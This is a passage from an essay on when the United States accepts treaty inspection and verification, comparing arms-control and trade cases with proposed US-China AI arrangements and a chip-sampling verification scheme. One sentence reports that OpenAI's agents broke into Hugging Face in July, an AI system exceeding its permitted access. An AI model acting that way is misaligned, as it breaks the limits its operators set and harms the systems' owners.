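The October 1998 law implementing the convention repeated the rule on samples. It also lets the president refuse any inspection he decides may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right. Other governments can cite the American law to justify turning inspectors away. No president is known to have used the power, and no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

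Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention required the armed forces to give up little, because Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985. The chemical industry also supported the convention, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The industry's association thought those restrictions could cost its members $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not join.

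### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol under which countries would declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits and submit to investigations of suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and that no changes to the wording would fix it. He gave three main reasons. Inspections would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a violator can clean it before inspectors arrive. Visits would expose American defences against germ weapons and drug companies' trade secrets. The protocol might also weaken export controls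 on biological equipment.

The second reason looked stronger a few weeks later, when the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, one of which had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the work defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. The protocol never reached the Senate, so George W. Bush's administration alone was responsible for the refusal.

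In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the 1972 convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work, and software would not remove the US objection to letting outsiders see its laboratories.

### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. It does not require the United States to accept these checks. During the negotiations, West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors, so in 1967 Lyndon Johnson offered to open American facilities to inspection as well.

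President Johnson's offer to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency excluded activities with "direct national security significance", and the agreement that took effect in 1980 kept that exclusion. The United States gives the agency a list of eligible sites, and the agency chooses a few to inspect. A later agreement, in force since 2009, gives inspectors more information and access but has the same exclusion. The United States accepted foreign inspectors voluntarily, and before the Soviet Union did, because it could keep them away from everything that mattered to its military.

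### New START

New START had no such exclusion for the weapons it covered. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads, so inspectors learned the number without seeing the design.

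The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, with 13 Republicans in favour. The two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they agreed to pause them because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, but Russia refused, according to NTI, a nuclear security foundation. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the limits on warheads but stopped exchanging data, and the United States withheld its own data in response.

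The limits then lasted three years without inspections. Thomas Wright, who worked on strategy in Joe Biden's White House, described this to RFE/RL as a "zombie extension". In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump declined, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, 2026).

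Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants a successor to New START to include China. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), no negotiations were under way by December. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but that commits them to very little.

Some of the less intrusive arrangements have lasted longer. American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres still operate around the clock, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. On 11 September 2001, American officials used theirs to reassure the Kremlin that the US defensive alert was not aimed at Russia. Notification requires less of each side, so governments have less reason to end it when they quarrel.

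### Trade judgments

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The WTO ended that right. Panels judge complaints, and until 2019 a losing government could appeal to a standing body of seven judges. Its ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could ask for permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods.

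Congress accepted the World Trade Organization's (WTO) system for settling disputes in 1994 through a congressional-executive agreement, by 288 votes to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate. The implementing law provides that no WTO ruling can override American law, so Congress or the president decides how to respond. The threat of retaliation still worked in December 2003, when George W. Bush lifted his steel tariffs after the WTO ruled against them and the European Union prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American exports.

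American officials complained more as the World Trade Organization repeatedly ruled against the duties that the United States imposes on unfairly cheap imports. They said the appeals judges were inventing obligations that governments had never accepted. Barack Obama's administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016. Trump's blocked every appointment from 2017, and in December 2019 the appeals body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case. Biden's administration continued the block. Panels still issue rulings, but a government that loses can now appeal to a body with no judges and leave the case unresolved.

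### What the cases share

Thimm reproduces a 2005 list of 43 prominent treaties. The United States had joined four of the eight on peace and security, the kind most likely to involve inspection, but only 11 of the other 35. The numbers are small, but they suggest that American decisions depend more on the terms of inspection than on a dislike of inspection itself.

| Case | Did rivals accept the same duties? | Could the United States detect cheating? | What could it keep back? | Support in both parties? | Result |
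|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, 1980 | No | Not needed | All military activities | Yes | Accepted, still in force |
| Trade judgments, 1995 | Yes | Yes, mostly from public records | Its own laws, and measures for national security | Yes in 1994, less later | Accepted, appeals blocked since 2019 |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Yes | Partly | Any site the president chooses | Yes | Accepted, still in force |
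| Biological protocol, 2001 | Yes | No, officials thought | Too little, officials thought | No vote | Rejected |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Yes, with satellites and inspections | Everything outside agreed sites | Yes | Accepted, expired in 2026 |

The United States usually accepts inspection and joint enforcement on reciprocal terms, but the nuclear safeguards show that reciprocity is not essential. Reciprocity can end an arrangement as well as start one, as when the United States stopped sharing data once Russia did.

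A treaty that limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons is the best evidence that verification matters. Richard Nixon signed it in 1974, but it stalled for 16 years, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country took instruments to the other's test site and measured a blast there. The two governments then wrote new verification rules, and in September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0. The end of the Cold War also helped.

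The United States has also accepted agreements that it could not verify well. The Senate unanimously approved the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1974 because Nixon had already ended the American germ-weapons programme. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, its intelligence agencies doubted that they could detect a small weapons programme abroad, but it was already destroying its own stocks. The United States seems to care more about verification when it would have to give up more.

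The United States has been more consistent in insisting on exemptions. In 1997 Clinton refused to sign the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines after other governments rejected his request for an exception for the Korean peninsula. The United States has also used reservations to human rights treaties to keep the International Court of Justice from judging its conduct, as Thimm notes. New START came closest to an exception because it opened to inspection the weapons that the armed forces most wanted to protect, but inspectors still could not see the warheads' design.

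All the approved treaties had support from both parties, partly because they needed it to pass. Treaties require a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and neither party has held 67 seats since 1967. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had reciprocal duties, a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections, but the Senate rejected it in 1999, with only four Republicans voting in favor.

### The US-China incident channel

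The United States and China have so far discussed only the mildest forms of enforcement for AI. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman call this agreement the most significant result of the talks in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Werbach describes it as a signed agreement, but the two governments announced it only in their accounts of the meeting.

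On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not up for negotiation. The two governments agreed on a channel when Xi visited Washington that week.

The channel was still not working in mid-November, and senior officials were relying on direct contact instead, VOA reported, citing Reuters. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear which incidents warrant an alert, so an American official with access to the channel in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, could not have known whether to use it.

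The hotline between Washington and Moscow took ten weeks from signature to first message in 1963, so eight weeks is not a long delay in itself. But the hotline agreement had an annex specifying the cables, equipment and languages, whereas the AI channel has no published text.

The channel meets most of the conditions that the older cases suggest. Both sides would have the same duty, each would decide what to report, neither would have to admit outsiders to its laboratories, and Congress would not need to vote. The channel does not meet the condition of verification, because a government could probably hide an incident without being caught. But that would leave the other side little worse off than if the channel did not exist.

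China's record on nuclear warnings gives some reason for hope. It has refused to sign new agreements to notify others of missile launches, but it voluntarily warned the United States and others before its Pacific tests in 2024 and 2026. However, it suspended arms control talks with the Biden administration because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could do the same with an AI channel.

### Trump's refusal and the Shenzhen understanding

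Two days after Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that he "would rather not integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). On 29 September he said that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

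These statements do not necessarily contradict the incident channel, because Trump objected to "putting on brakes" and to sharing an advantage, and a warning system does neither. His tone softened in November after he met Xi in Shenzhen. He spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of trillions of dollars in value, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

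The only specific result concerned military AI, and it rests on what Bessent told CNBC on 20 November. He described it in two ways, saying that humans would always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" would start without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him.

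The second version allows a drone to pick its own targets after a commander launches an attack, and the first does not. No written statement from the talks contains either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

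A promise to keep people in charge of approving strikes would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images cannot show whether a person or a program approved a strike. Even an inspector with access to the weapon would learn only how its software worked that day. Congress could at least strengthen the American side of the promise. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment in military uses of AI, but neither has passed. Meanwhile, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command to expand the use of drones and AI.

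### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

The United States has more openly resisted binding rules on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva to decide what to do next.

Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November the members agreed to work on an accord for two more years and left open whether it would be binding. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop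 international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out that the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States could have ended the talks but instead let them continue without accepting a binding result, much as it let the UN's AI panel pass by consensus in 2025.

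Supporters of a ban could leave this forum and write a treaty by majority vote, as governments did with landmines. That treaty would be stronger, but probably without the United States, Russia or Israel. If they stay, they will probably have to accept exemptions broad enough to satisfy the countries that build the weapons. Neither route seems likely to produce inspections, since the existing convention has none.

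### The case for a verified AI treaty

The argument for a treaty starts from the claim that advanced AI could endanger every country, including the one that builds it first. If so, the United States and China would both gain by slowing down together. Verification would let each government see whether the other was complying and resume its own work if not.

Chips make inspection more plausible for AI than for biological weapons. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, few companies make them, and large data centres are visible from space and draw a lot of power. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to show that their fingerprints came from training runs it had declared. Inspectors could check this by repeating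 a small part of a run.

Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a banned training run. A randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of not being part of that run, so inspectors who check *n* random chips would miss the run with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. Checking 299 chips brings that below 5 percent. Inspectors could therefore check a small share of a country's chips, but they would need a reliable list of all of them.

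Whether 95 percent is good enough depends on the stakes. Say that a treaty is worth 1 to the United States if China complies, nothing if inspectors catch China cheating in time, and −5 if they miss it. If the chance that China cheats is one half, and inspectors catch cheating with probability *d*, the treaty's value is

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × (1 − d) × 5,

which is positive only if *d* is above 80 percent. Random sampling would pass this test. But if there is a one in four chance that China would use a hidden site missing from the list, *d* falls to 0.75 × 95, or about 71 percent, and the treaty fails it.

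The values are invented, and the dispute is largely about what they should be. Someone who thinks losing the AI race would be 50 times as bad as a successful treaty would be good would accept a treaty only if inspectors succeeded more than 98 percent of the time. Someone who thinks the two are about equal would accept almost any inspection that had some chance of working. Better technology can raise the inspectors' success rate, *d*, but it cannot settle how bad losing the race would be.

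### The case against

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI. Nuclear treaties had a clear aim, and the weapons needed scarce materials that inspectors could track. But governments do not agree on what makes an AI system safe, and advanced training is becoming affordable to more of them. Monitoring AI would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would be unlikely to grant. McBride and Thierer also expect authoritarian governments to cheat while the United States complies and loses its lead.

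Concern about cheating is well founded, since the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. But that convention had no inspectors. A treaty with inspections can still fail, but the failure is easier to detect. Under New START, Russia admitted American inspectors to its missile bases for nine years, and when it stopped, the United States knew immediately.

Their point about access has weakened a little since January 2025. Several leading companies have now promised to admit outside auditors or evaluators, though a company that accepts an American auditor may still refuse a Chinese inspector. Shavit's method would ease the problem because inspectors would see fingerprints of a model instead of the model itself, but it covers training and would reveal little about how anyone uses the finished system.

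The hardest objection concerns sites exempt from inspection. The chemical and nuclear cases suggest that senators would insist on a right to keep inspectors out of sensitive sites, and China would claim the same right. Such exemptions did little harm to the nuclear safeguards, which were never meant to limit American weapons. In AI, the sites each government most wanted to hide might contain the systems the other most feared. Werbach doubts that either country would give up using AI for cyberattacks or for recruiting spies, and the same models can also do civilian work.

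China might also refuse. It rejects nuclear limits, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and a limit on computing power would similarly preserve an American lead. Trump makes the opposite objection, that cooperation would help China catch up. These objections cannot both be right about the same treaty, but both governments could still reject it.

Scientists can work on some of the technical questions before the political ones are settled. Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, want more scientists in the unofficial talks between the United States and China. Bessent said before Shenzhen that the two governments would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems. Engineers from both countries could try out a method like Shavit's on a small cluster that neither government cares about, as nuclear scientists tried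 theirs in 1988. But the nuclear scientists were testing a method for a treaty that had already been signed, and no American or Chinese leader has yet proposed an AI treaty.
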